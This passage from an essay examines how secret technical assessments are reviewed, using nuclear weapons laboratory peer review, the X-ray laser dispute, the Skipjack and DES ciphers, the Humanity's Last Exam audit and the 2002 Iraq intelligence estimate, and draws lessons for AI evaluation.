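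The method is powerful because a reviewer who starts from someone else's report can easily accept an assumption that the report doesn't mention. A team that starts from the original records has to make its own assumptions, so comparing the two analyses may reveal where the assumptions differ. Even here the teams weren't completely separate, since both drew their component specialists mainly from Albuquerque. The laboratories didn't repeat the exercise and instead used smaller, less formal reviews that people found less cumbersome.

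Something similar happened in 2001 as a by-product of other work, when the government assigned Livermore to refurbish a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Livermore's engineers had to understand the design thoroughly before changing anything, and Los Alamos then reviewed the changes several times.

Since 2003 the law has required a red team for the annual assessment of each warhead. The red team challenges the design team's assumptions and conclusions and reports to the laboratory director. This takes much less work than a second full analysis, but a red team that works from the design team's analysis may have no calculation of its own to compare with it.

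In 2008 the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos, together with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), set up a more ambitious form of cross-laboratory review called the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. If Los Alamos is responsible for a warhead, its director chooses questions about the weapon's safety, reliability or effectiveness and sends them to a team at Livermore. The Livermore team builds its own computer model of the warhead and checks that the model reproduces past test results. It then simulates the weapon's performance using its own methods and reports directly to the Los Alamos director. The Los Alamos design team responds, and the director considers both views before writing the annual letter on the warhead's condition.

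When two teams get similar results from different assumptions and methods, the laboratories tend to trust those results. When the results differ, the laboratories look for the reason, which improves their understanding of how to model the weapon. But agreement doesn't prove that the results are right, because both laboratories check their models against the same archive of old tests. If that archive has no data on how a particular material behaves after 40 years, both models could match the archive and each other and still be wrong.

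### What the reviewers found

Two of the best examples in the National Academies' report involve people who had never worked on nuclear weapons. In one, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment found a mathematical error in the work behind a safety feature at Sandia, which Sandia's staff had missed in their own reviews. The US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

The other example concerns plutonium, which may change with age in ways that affect a weapon. Livermore and Los Alamos disagreed about how much this mattered and were designing experiments to find out. Someone who had worked on nuclear fuel suggested a different approach that gave them a better understanding of the problem, and both laboratories adopted it.

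A strict need-to-know rule could easily have excluded both the British reviewer and the fuel specialist, because nobody could have known beforehand what error the first would find or what idea the second would suggest. However, two cases aren't enough to show how often a newcomer helps, especially as the laboratories chose them to illustrate the value of outside review.

Review by rivals and insiders was also useful. Livermore and Los Alamos settled some long-standing disagreements about the properties of plutonium by comparing how well each laboratory's approach fitted the data. Sandia formed review teams to find ways to refurbish a bomb for less, and they identified an option that saved over $1 billion.

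Even when reviewers find a real problem, the people responsible may not act on it. Reviewers at Sandia once noticed that a part was deteriorating, but the production team did not fully deal with the problem. Someone suggested to the committee that a more rigorous review might have persuaded the team to spend the money. The Air Force and Navy have also declined to act on some recommendations, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

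The committee conceded that reviews had led to few major changes of course. It thought this was partly because the laboratories' teams usually get things right, and partly because much of the benefit comes before the review. Designers who know that experts will soon question them redo their calculations and often notice their own mistakes. This benefit requires only a deadline, which nuclear tests once provided, and reviewers the designers respect, so secrecy hardly interferes with it.

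The committee also looked for cases in which a review had missed a problem, and found no clear example. This is only somewhat reassuring. Readers keep finding mistakes in published papers that peer review missed, but a secret report has far fewer readers, and since 1992 the laboratories have had no nuclear explosions to check it against. The committee also learned about the reviews largely from the laboratories, and some of its members had taken part in the military's annual review of the weapons, which the report praises. Its conclusion that peer review at the laboratories was "healthy and robust" may well be right, but an outsider would have trouble checking it.

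### The replacement warhead contest

The committee did find one badly run review, held as part of selecting a design for the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The government wanted this new warhead to be more dependable and easier to manufacture than the old weapons, without needing a nuclear test. Livermore and Los Alamos competed to design it, each with its own Sandia team. In the review, each side criticised the other's design at a large meeting that included staff from the Defense Department and the NNSA.

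The criticism improved both designs. But officials heard the scientists' objections before the scientists could raise them with each other or answer them. The meeting left deep resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that still existed in 2015. Congress then cancelled the programme before either side had built a prototype, so neither learned whether its design could be manufactured.

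Scientific journals avoid much of this trouble by keeping the first round of review private. A referee's report usually goes to the editor and the author, who can correct an embarrassing mistake before anyone else reads the paper. In the warhead contest, the first readers of the criticism included the people who would choose the winner. The National Academies recommended that in future the NNSA write down its requirements and selection criteria before work starts, and let the laboratories review each other's work and respond to the reviews before they present the work to anyone outside the agency.

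The 2008 assessment process is private. Its results go to the director who requested them, and no funding depends on them. Current and former directors told the committee that it succeeds because it has no winner or loser. But because the process is private, officials in Washington depend on the director to report an awkward disagreement fairly, and the director has some reason to play it down when their own laboratory is responsible for the weapon.

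### JASON

A reviewer from the rival laboratory still belongs to the weapons world. JASON, a group of academics who advise the American government on military science, offers more independent reviewers with clearances. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes the group as autonomous. It formed in 1960, when some physicists got Pentagon money for a summer of study. Hemley, a physicist and chemist who is a member, told WAMC radio that members' clearances let them work on any problem.

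In practice, JASON depends on agencies to commission its work. Its clients have included the CIA and the NNSA, and it wrote a report on stockpile stewardship in 1994, the year before President Clinton announced the programme. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* reports that in 2019 the NNSA was considering three more JASON studies, one of them on plutonium ageing. A clearance lets a member read a secret file if the agency that holds it wants an opinion, but it doesn't let JASON search for the assessment that most needs review.

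The Federation of American Scientists notes that JASON's impact is hard to assess because it doesn't publicise its membership, its meetings are closed and most of its reports are classified. If JASON tells an agency that a programme rests on a bad calculation, outsiders may never know whether the agency fixed the problem or ignored the report.

JASON has defended its independence, but it depends on its clients for money. In the early 2000s it resisted a Pentagon attempt to appoint some of its members. Prothom Alo's *Trump's war on science* quotes David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who said admiringly that the group "doesn't always give people the answers they want". In March 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a contract with JASON that had lasted 42 years, and another Pentagon office took it over that June. According to the Nautilus Institute, the group had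 about 50 members and received $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies.

The Pentagon cancelled JASON's contract again in 2019. This time, other agencies had also been using the contract to commission studies. An official quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* did not know the reason for the cancellation, and the responsible office refused to discuss it. Congress then told the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis", but the Pentagon requested no money to do so. The Federation's *JASON Abides* reports that the House added $3 million, and that money was in a defence bill close to passing in December 2020.

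The Pentagon may have had good reasons for both decisions, but an adviser whose contract can be ended without explanation has an incentive to be agreeable. JASON's record suggests that its members mostly resisted that incentive. They had academic careers to return to, which a weapons designer who annoys a laboratory director may not have.

### Keeping reviewers independent

Review inside the secret world can therefore find errors and repeat and improve earlier work, but its success depends heavily on who receives the criticism. The rival laboratory's assessment goes to a director who must sign a letter about the weapon and can order more work on it. Ulam had no such reader in 1950. His calculation was correct, but the laboratory kept working on Teller's experiment.

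Reviewers' careers also matter. When a Livermore scientist finds a fault in a Los Alamos warhead, nobody loses a contract, and both laboratories learn more about the weapon. The committee thought this gave working scientists a strong incentive to take part. But in the replacement warhead contest, admitting an error could have helped the other side win. It is also worth getting security clearances for a few people from other fields, though they can't replace reviewers who know the weapons well. The fuel specialist's idea was useful partly because plutonium experts at two laboratories could judge it and carry it out.

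The condition that reviewers have their own tools is the one most at risk. Livermore and Los Alamos use different codes and different models of the physics, and maintaining both costs money. The Energy Department and others have encouraged them to cooperate more closely, including by sharing codes and methods of analysis, and many staff and managers now move between the laboratories. These changes save effort and spread good ideas, but they also make reviewers more likely to make the same mistakes as the people whose work they review.

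Some observers told the committee they were worried about this. The committee advised the directors to watch who sits on review panels, and recommended that both laboratories keep independent design capabilities with different approaches and methods. It thought doing so was probably worth the extra cost.

AI companies that reviewed one another's tests could lose their independence in the same way. Suppose two companies test the model from the invented example using the same software, which cuts error messages short. Each gets a score of 41 and takes the other's result as confirmation. A third evaluator using different software might have got 63.

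## What did outsiders find when secret assessments were opened?

When reviewers with clearances make the same mistake, only an outside check is likely to reveal it, and the public record contains few such checks. One of the best documented concerns a laser weapon, and two others concern ciphers, which scramble messages so that only someone with the key can read them. An audit of a public AI test shows what the same kind of check can do when nothing is secret.

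### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s, scientists at Livermore were trying to turn the energy of a nuclear explosion into an intense beam of X-rays. Edward Teller, a co-founder of the laboratory, and his protégé Lowell Wood hoped the beam would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The work became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme President Reagan announced in March 1983, which newspapers called "Star Wars".

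Livermore ran an apparently successful test of the laser on 16 December 1983. Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), he reported that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a far brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single device the size of an executive desk "could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force". Super-Excalibur was still mostly theoretical and had not undergone a nuclear test.

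Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of the laser programme, thought these letters much too optimistic. He drafted a reply to Keyworth saying that the agreement was only "qualitative" and that the laser wasn't ready for engineering. In a draft letter to Nitze, he called a weapon like the one Teller described "Not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send either letter, and Woodruff didn't. He resigned as associate director in October 1985.

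Other scientists had meanwhile found a fault in the measurements. Livermore judged the beam's brightness by the light from reflectors, but the heat of the explosion could make the reflectors glow too. George Maenchen, a physicist at Livermore, pointed out soon after the 1983 test that nobody had calibrated the instrument for this. In August 1984, Los Alamos measured the laser by a different method in one of its own tests and found little or no sign of laser light. After another apparent success at Livermore in March 1985, Los Alamos did the missing calibration and confirmed the problem.

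That April, Wood briefed the director of the CIA using test figures that Livermore later found to be wrong and corrected in the summer. If the fault also affected the 1983 test, as Maenchen's warning implies, it had gone uncorrected for about 18 months. The cross-laboratory review worked as it should, but the finding went to people at the two laboratories and their sponsors. The officials who had read Teller's letters had no particular reason to hear about it.

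The press revealed the problem in November 1985. Thirty members of Congress then asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test, which would cost $30 million, until the laboratory had fixed the instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of 'Star Wars' Laser Test*. The test went ahead in December with a new reflector. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* recounts that the test showed the beam was dimmer than Livermore had thought, and that efforts to focus the beam also failed. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel with access to the secret work reported that many of the physical concepts behind the weapon still needed validation.

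### Livermore's defence

Batzel had reasons for holding back Woodruff's letters. He told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and wouldn't misread him. Teller's later letters violated no law of physics and contained many qualifiers. Woodruff's draft to Nitze also asked for specific funding, and such requests were supposed to go through the Energy Department. Batzel wanted Woodruff to make his case in person. Woodruff spent about two hours with Nitze and met briefly with Keyworth, but he never got to put his views to McFarlane or the CIA director.

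GAO also found that Woodruff and other managers had often made statements similar to Teller's. About two weeks after drafting his letter to Keyworth, Woodruff sent officials a memorandum that described two of the three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". The managers' estimates of when the original laser would reach its target brightness broadly matched Teller's. An investigator for the University of California, which ran the laboratory, called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987).

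The Energy Department commissioned reviews from a former president of Sandia and a former director of Livermore. Both reviewers concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken for themselves, not for the laboratory. Officials who had heard the claims said they had not felt misled. Their statements are some evidence that they weren't, but people who have backed an expensive project are unlikely to say that its advocates fooled them.

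These points make it hard to call the affair a simple case of fraud, but they don't establish that the claims were sound, and GAO did not try to find out whether they were. It checked Teller's and Wood's statements against the laboratory's official statements, so if both relied on the same faulty measurements, Teller's and Wood's statements would still pass. GAO also worked from written documents as far as it could, and Batzel's decision had kept Woodruff's objections out of the letters that officials received. One of the Energy Department's reviewers conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had put more of his views in writing.

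GAO also didn't compare Teller's claim about the desk-sized weapon with official statements, because the weapon was still theoretical. In 1986, a House committee asked Batzel whether any data supported the claim. He said none did, but he later told GAO that none refuted it either.

An earlier review had also addressed a narrow question. In *SDI Program* (1986), GAO agreed with the Energy Department that the instrument had no "design flaw", but confirmed that it had given inaccurate readings of the laser's power. GAO said it could not explain its conclusion about the design in an unclassified document, so the public had no way to learn how both findings could be true.

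A congressman called the 1988 report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked GAO to retract it. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported in 1989 that GAO had refused. GAO said that some scientists it had interviewed might since have changed their minds, but that it had accurately reported what they told it.

Energy Secretary John Herrington sided with Teller and complained that opponents of missile defence were using Woodruff. He wanted the dispute "fought out inside the lab", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. But Woodruff had already tried that for two years, and Batzel made the final decision on what went out in writing.

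Open science had already produced a mistaken claim about X-ray lasers. In 1972, Hecht writes, a team at the University of Utah fired an ordinary laser at a thin layer of gelatin containing copper sulphate, found spots on nearby X-ray film, and published them as evidence of an X-ray laser. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the result and soon lost interest. Nobody worked out what had made the spots, but the mistake did little harm because the experiment was cheap to repeat.

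Secrecy is only part of the difference between the two cases. Even if Livermore had published everything, universities could not have run nuclear tests to check its results.

### Skipjack

In April 1993 the American government proposed an encryption system that would protect private telephone calls and messages while letting the police listen in when they had legal authority. The NSA had designed its cipher, Skipjack, and classified it Secret. With each encrypted message, a device would send a block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained an encrypted copy of the conversation's key. Two agencies would each hold half of the number needed to decrypt that key, an arrangement called key escrow.

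People had little reason to trust a cipher they could not examine, so the government promised to let outside experts study it and publish their findings. It invited 11 experts, and five accepted. They first met on 21 June and signed their report, *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), on 28 July.

Dozens of NSA evaluators had already tried to break the Skipjack cipher, many of them for at least a year. The panel acknowledged that it couldn't match this in five weeks. It mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and evaluated Skipjack, and ran some tests of its own at the NSA with help from NSA staff. One of the five panel members was also working on an AT&T telephone that would use the chip. These conditions were far from ideal, but the panel disclosed them, so readers could judge how far to trust its conclusions.

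The panel considered two kinds of attack. The first is to try every key. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, against 56 for the existing standard, DES, so there were about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years (24 × 1.5) before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993. The second kind uses a weakness in the cipher to find the key faster. The panel saw "no significant risk" of this, even if an attacker knew the whole design.

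Brickell and colleagues left the key-escrow system for a later report because parts of it were still being designed. That report apparently never appeared. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the key-escrow system.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described the flaw. A receiving device would decrypt a message only if the access field sent with it passed a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data. The checksum had only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so a sender who wanted to avoid the police could feed random fields to their own device until one passed. The receiving device would accept this field and decrypt the message normally, but officials who tried to unlock the field would get a useless number.

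On the prototype cards that Blaze tested, finding such a field took about 42 minutes on average. This was too slow for a telephone call, but a patient person could do it for email or stored files. The flaw had remained for a little over a year after the announcement.

The panel had explained that Skipjack had to stay secret partly because anyone who knew the design could build devices that used the cipher without giving the police access. Blaze got round police access without knowing the design, because the weakness he used was in a part of the escrow system that the secrecy didn't cover.

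The government declassified Skipjack in June 1998, and academic cryptographers began publishing observations almost at once. Within months, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, or repeated scrambling steps. They identified differences between two messages that could never produce certain differences between the encrypted versions, then discarded any key that implied such a result. The attack was slightly faster than trying every key, but it did not break the full 32-round cipher, so the panel's verdict stood.

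The verdict omitted the margin, as the weapons laboratories would have called it. "No significant risk" could describe a cipher that resists every known attack with ten rounds to spare or with only one, and after 1998 Skipjack appeared to have only one. Perhaps the NSA already knew about this kind of attack and had chosen 32 rounds as just enough. Outsiders could not tell, but they had reason to take the possibility seriously because something very similar had happened with DES.

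### DES

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard in the early 1970s, with advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it in 1977. The cipher was published without the reasons for its design. Critics were especially suspicious of its substitution tables, which replace small groups of bits with others according to a fixed list. They feared that the NSA had chosen the entries to give itself a hidden way to break the cipher.

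Around 1990, Biham and Shamir published a new method called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would predict reveal information about the key. The method quickly broke several ciphers, but DES resisted it unusually well. When Biham and Shamir replaced DES's tables with random ones, the cipher became much weaker. Their best attack on the original DES needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or about 140 trillion, which no attacker could realistically obtain.

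Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith was defending his own team's work, but Biham and Shamir's experiment with random tables supports his account without relying on anyone's memory.

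Secrecy succeeded in this case. A small group found a dangerous method, protected the public's cipher against it, and kept the method from most of the world for about 16 years. The argument for secrecy was much like the one OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 for restricting information about the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found.

Keeping the method secret also did harm. Designers who did not know about it kept producing ciphers that it could break, such as the Japanese cipher FEAL in 1987. And because IBM could not explain its tables, honest critics spent years suspecting a trapdoor that apparently did not exist.

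The critics did better on key length, which they could judge for themselves. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that a 56-bit key was too short, since someone with enough money could build a machine to try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built such a machine for less than $250,000, and it found a key in under three days.

### Humanity's Last Exam

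The two ciphers took years to check because the government or IBM had withheld something the checkers needed. Outsiders checked an AI test much sooner. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, with about 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. They published most of the questions and answers and kept a separate set private to detect models that had memorised the exam.

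FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, audited the chemistry and biology questions that July. One of its AI systems searched the literature for evidence about each answer, and human experts then examined 150 of the questions. The experts judged that published research directly contradicted 29 per cent of the official answers and supported 51 per cent. The rest depended on unstated assumptions. The official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson, an artificial element that may not be a gas and of which scientists have made only a few atoms.

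FutureHouse reported 29 per cent, plus or minus 3.7 points. With 150 questions, 3.7 points is one standard error, so the 95 per cent range is roughly 22 to 37 per cent. The exam's makers had experts review the same kind of question and found about 18 per cent. Some of the gap may come from the groups' different standards, since an answer that contradicts the literature isn't quite the same as one an expert disagrees with. The makers said they would keep revising the exam, and have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

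The exam's design helps to explain the errors. Its makers accepted only questions that leading AI models had got wrong. This removed easy questions, but it also favoured questions with a wrong official answer, because a model that gave the right answer would appear to have failed. Reviewers were supposed to catch these, but according to FutureHouse, their instructions excused them from fully verifying an answer's justification if that would take more than five minutes.

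Wrong answers like these would be more serious in a secret test of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model gets 75 of 100 questions about biological weapons right, and 29 of the official answers are wrong. A model that knew everything would score about 71 unless it shared some of the mistakes, so the developer would release it without the safeguards. The few people allowed to see the questions might never notice the mistakes, especially if they had written the questions. FutureHouse found the errors in the public exam within six months, but it couldn't have audited the private set.

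### Why these cases can't give an error rate

We can't tell from these cases how often secret assessments are wrong. Suppose two secret programmes have each produced 1,000 assessments. The first has made five mistakes and the second has made 100, but five from each have become public, so the two programmes look the same from outside.

Each secret case also came to light in a different way. Woodruff's complaint reached the newspapers because someone posted a copy to a group of scientists who mostly opposed the missile-defence programme. Woodruff called the release "totally inappropriate". The public could examine Skipjack only after the government decided it no longer needed to be secret. Coppersmith explained the DES tables after other people had independently discovered the method. People learned how wrong the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons was only because an invasion let inspectors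 search the country.

The way assessments become public can make secret work look better or worse than it is. Leaks are more likely when somebody is angry, so they tend to make it look worse. Governments may be readier to declassify work that makes them look good, and companies that are free to discuss past work may be readier to disclose it for the same reason. An assessment that was wrong but never led to a visible failure will probably stay secret, as will one that was right but drew no attention.

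FutureHouse could estimate an error rate because it could choose questions from the whole public set instead of waiting for mistakes to surface. A secret programme could do the same by picking old assessments at random and having them redone by people with clearances who had not worked on them.

### Where the errors were

The cases suggest that reviewers need to examine the instruments as well as the conclusions. In the X-ray laser programme, people argued about how strongly to word the conclusions while the instrument was giving false readings. An AI evaluator's instruments include the software that runs the tasks and the official answers used to mark them, and a reviewer who reads only the final report won't see either.

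Skipjack's flaw was at an interface, where one part of a system hands something to another. Mathematicians had examined the cipher for years, but it depended on a 16-bit checksum to ensure the police could also read the message. An AI company may likewise test its model and its safety filter thoroughly but separately, then connect them in a way that lets some requests skip the filter.

The reviewers' instructions mattered at least as much. GAO was asked whether Teller's and Wood's statements were accurate, but it checked whether they matched the laboratory's own. Brickell's panel was right about Skipjack, five years before anyone outside could test its answer, but it left the escrow system for later. The exam's reviewers could stop after five minutes. All of these reviewers could have missed things without being careless or dishonest.

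A company can therefore get a favourable review of a secret evaluation from good reviewers by asking them only whether its staff followed the written procedure. The reviewers could truthfully say yes without considering whether the procedure was good enough.

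## Does secrecy produce groupthink, and what counters it?

Good reviewers can miss a mistake because they were asked the wrong question or because they all think alike. In the second case, adding more reviewers helps little. Secret programmes seem especially prone to this problem, since the people allowed to comment on the work have often passed through the same few institutions. Critics usually call the result groupthink, meaning a group's tendency to move towards agreement instead of testing its assumptions. The psychological theory of groupthink is less well established than the term's popularity suggests, but secrecy can lead people to share an error even without groupthink.

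### Janis's theory

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain how capable advisers had made disastrous decisions, such as President Kennedy's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. In his account, members of a close-knit group under stress come to value agreement over accuracy, especially when they know what the leader prefers. They keep their doubts to themselves, and each takes the others' silence for consent. According to The Psychologist, the group then discusses only a few alternatives, ignores new information about the risks of its chosen plan, makes little use of experts and doesn't prepare for failure. Janis thought groups were more likely to behave this way when cut off from outside opinion, so his theory suggests that secrecy can encourage groupthink.

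The evidence for groupthink is thinner. Janis relied on case studies, and an investigator who starts with a disaster and looks for signs of conformity will nearly always find some, because groups that decide well also tend to agree by the end. Later writers applied the theory to the Ford Edsel, thalidomide and the Challenger space shuttle, yet *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of it. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the historical cases and laboratory tests, and credited the theory mainly with stimulating research. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that experimenters had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, with mixed results. *Beyond Fiasco* compares the theory to Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which many people accepted before research failed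 to support much of it.

Attributing a secret programme's mistake to groupthink is therefore risky, because secrecy could cause a shared error in more ordinary ways. It can leave a programme with a handful of reviewers who trained together, stop dissenters from appealing to anyone outside, and let decision-makers see conclusions without the doubts that came with them.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

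Suppose ten reviewers each estimate how capable an AI model is, and their manager averages the estimates. The average is better than one person's estimate because some reviewers guess too high and others too low. If they all learned from the same teacher, they may all guess too low. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 when one reviewer's error tells you nothing about another's and 1 when they always make the same error. If every pair of reviewers has the same correlation, ρ, then n reviewers are worth this many independent ones:

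n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 5.3. Hiring more people from the same background hardly helps, because even 100 reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to ten with a correlation of 0.5, and they need eight fewer clearances.

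Much the same happens when reviewers look for mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of the errors in a report, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, the share that gets past both is

0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195,

or about 20 per cent. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer misses 30. An independent second reviewer would catch 21 of those, but the correlated one catches only 10 or 11.

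I have no measured correlation to put into these formulas, and a secret programme probably doesn't either.

A secret programme could estimate how correlated its reviewers' errors are by planting known mistakes in a few reports and recording which reviewers miss which. Open fields have correlated errors too, since their members read the same textbooks, but anyone with a different background can join in. A secret programme has to find such people and give them security clearance, or pay for a second institution with its own methods, as the United States does with its two nuclear design laboratories.

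### Doubts that stay inside

A scientist who loses an argument in a secret programme can usually appeal only to the managers who have already said no, as happened with the X-ray laser. In an open field, the scientist could publish the objection for outsiders to judge. Without that audience, a dissenter has less reason to keep arguing, and colleagues who would have agreed may never hear the objection.

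Doubts can also disappear as results pass up an organisation. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of missile guidance, describes this pattern. The people who produce a piece of technical knowledge see a lot of uncertainty in it because they know which assumptions are shaky. People who are hostile to the programme, or committed to a rival one, also see a lot. Those who support the programme and use its results, but don't do the work themselves, are the most confident. MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough", because uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from the work. The trough is a rough picture of a common pattern and isn't based on measurements.

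Officials who use a test result tend to doubt it less than the testers or hostile outsiders do, and secrecy probably makes them doubt it even less. They may not be cleared to discuss how the testers got the result, and the outsiders who would have raised doubts can't see it at all.

Vague wording may have contributed to the Bay of Pigs decision, one of Janis's own cases of groupthink. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), military advisers gave the plan about a 30 per cent chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the phrase thought people would read it as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. Franker discussion among the advisers wouldn't have corrected the misunderstanding, because the written advice had already left out the number.

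### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, inspectors found that it had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) is the best account of how the agencies reached their judgement. The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people, read tens of thousands of pages, and concluded that most of the major judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

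The committee blamed a "group think" dynamic, citing Janis. Analysts presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes and interpreted almost everything accordingly. When they found little evidence, they concluded that Iraq was hiding it. They tended to assume that informants who denied the programmes were lying or ignorant. Intelligence collectors were instructed to find out the extent of Iraq's weapons work, but never whether there was any. In November 2002 UN inspectors returned to Iraq and found no sign of weapons work at a vaccine institute named in the estimate, which analysts attributed to the inspectors' inexperience.

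The agencies had red teams and devil's advocates for challenging such assumptions, but nobody used them. Officials circulated a draft on 23 September and printed the final version on 1 October, without showing it to outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". Outsiders may indeed have agreed about chemical and biological weapons, on which no agency dissented. If so, many people without clearances made the same error, and secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

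The agencies did disagree about nuclear weapons, so outsiders would have had a debate to join. Since spring 2001, the agencies had argued about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while others thought they were for artillery rockets. The CIA director, who was also the president's main intelligence adviser, said he didn't know about the disagreement until the drafting of the estimate in September 2002. The CIA had tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department's nuclear experts. One CIA analyst explained that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

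### One informant, 112 reports

The judgement about biological weapons depended heavily on claims about mobile factories, and most of the detail came from an Iraqi defector code-named CURVE BALL. Another country's intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said. The Senate committee received 112 reports from these interviews. By the formula for reviewers, 112 reports with a correlation of 1 are worth 112 / (1 + 111) = 1 independent report.

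The estimate cited sources besides CURVE BALL, but they added little. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them, a defector, a fabricator in May 2002, five months before the estimate. His only report on the subject described mobile research laboratories, not factories. Satellite pictures also reassured analysts because they showed buildings where CURVE BALL had said they would be. That suggested he knew the sites, but the pictures showed no mobile factories. A State Department analyst said that without CURVE BALL, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for such a programme and was trying to buy parts for it.

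Only one American official met CURVE BALL before the war, a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA. When they met in May 2000, CURVE BALL had a terrible hangover, and the specialist suspected he was an alcoholic. The specialist later heard that the foreign service was having trouble with CURVE BALL and wasn't sure he was who he claimed to be. Most of the biological weapons analysts at other agencies had CURVE BALL's reports, but the CIA did not send them the cables containing such doubts.

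Compartmentalization also gave people an easy answer to criticism. The CIA's lead analyst on the subject responded to the specialist's doubts by saying that there were multiple sources and that the specialist hadn't seen all the reporting. This may have been true, but people can't dispute evidence they aren't allowed to read. The specialist finally put his concerns in an email on 4 February 2003. The next day, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile factories to the United Nations.

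The CIA had good reason to protect its informants, who could be killed if Iraq identified them. But it could have said that most of these reports came from one man, who might be unreliable, without identifying him. An AI company could likewise tell every reader of its secret evaluations which results depend on the same software or questions, without revealing the questions.

### How the doubts disappeared

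Even readers with full access to the estimate got too simple a picture. The estimate said Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons and might hold 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it new. The committee traced this to a judgement that Iraq had been moving chemical munitions in spring 2002. That judgement was based largely on the presence of a particular kind of tanker truck, which analysts later said could also have been there for fire safety.

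The committee called this "layering". Suppose each of three inferences had a 70 per cent chance of being right: that the truck meant chemical weapons activity, that such activity meant Iraq was moving munitions, and that moving munitions meant new production. The chance that all three were right would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Each analyst could reasonably have thought their own step was likely, even though the conclusion was probably wrong.

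The summary also omitted other doubts. The main text gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme, "although credible evidence is limited". Officials left that clause out of the summary, partly to save space. The committee asked a State Department analyst whether someone who read only the summary would have been misled, and the analyst answered "Absolutely". This is an example of the certainty trough, but secrecy played little part, since the missing words were in the same document.

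### The case for political pressure

The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons, although many people think the agencies went wrong because the Bush administration wanted a reason to invade. None of the analysts the committee asked about such pressure reported any, but its chairman acknowledged that witnesses may be less candid with representatives of their own agencies in the room. Three Democratic members, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, complained that the report failed to explain the "environment of intense pressure" in which analysts worked after officials had stated their conclusions in public.

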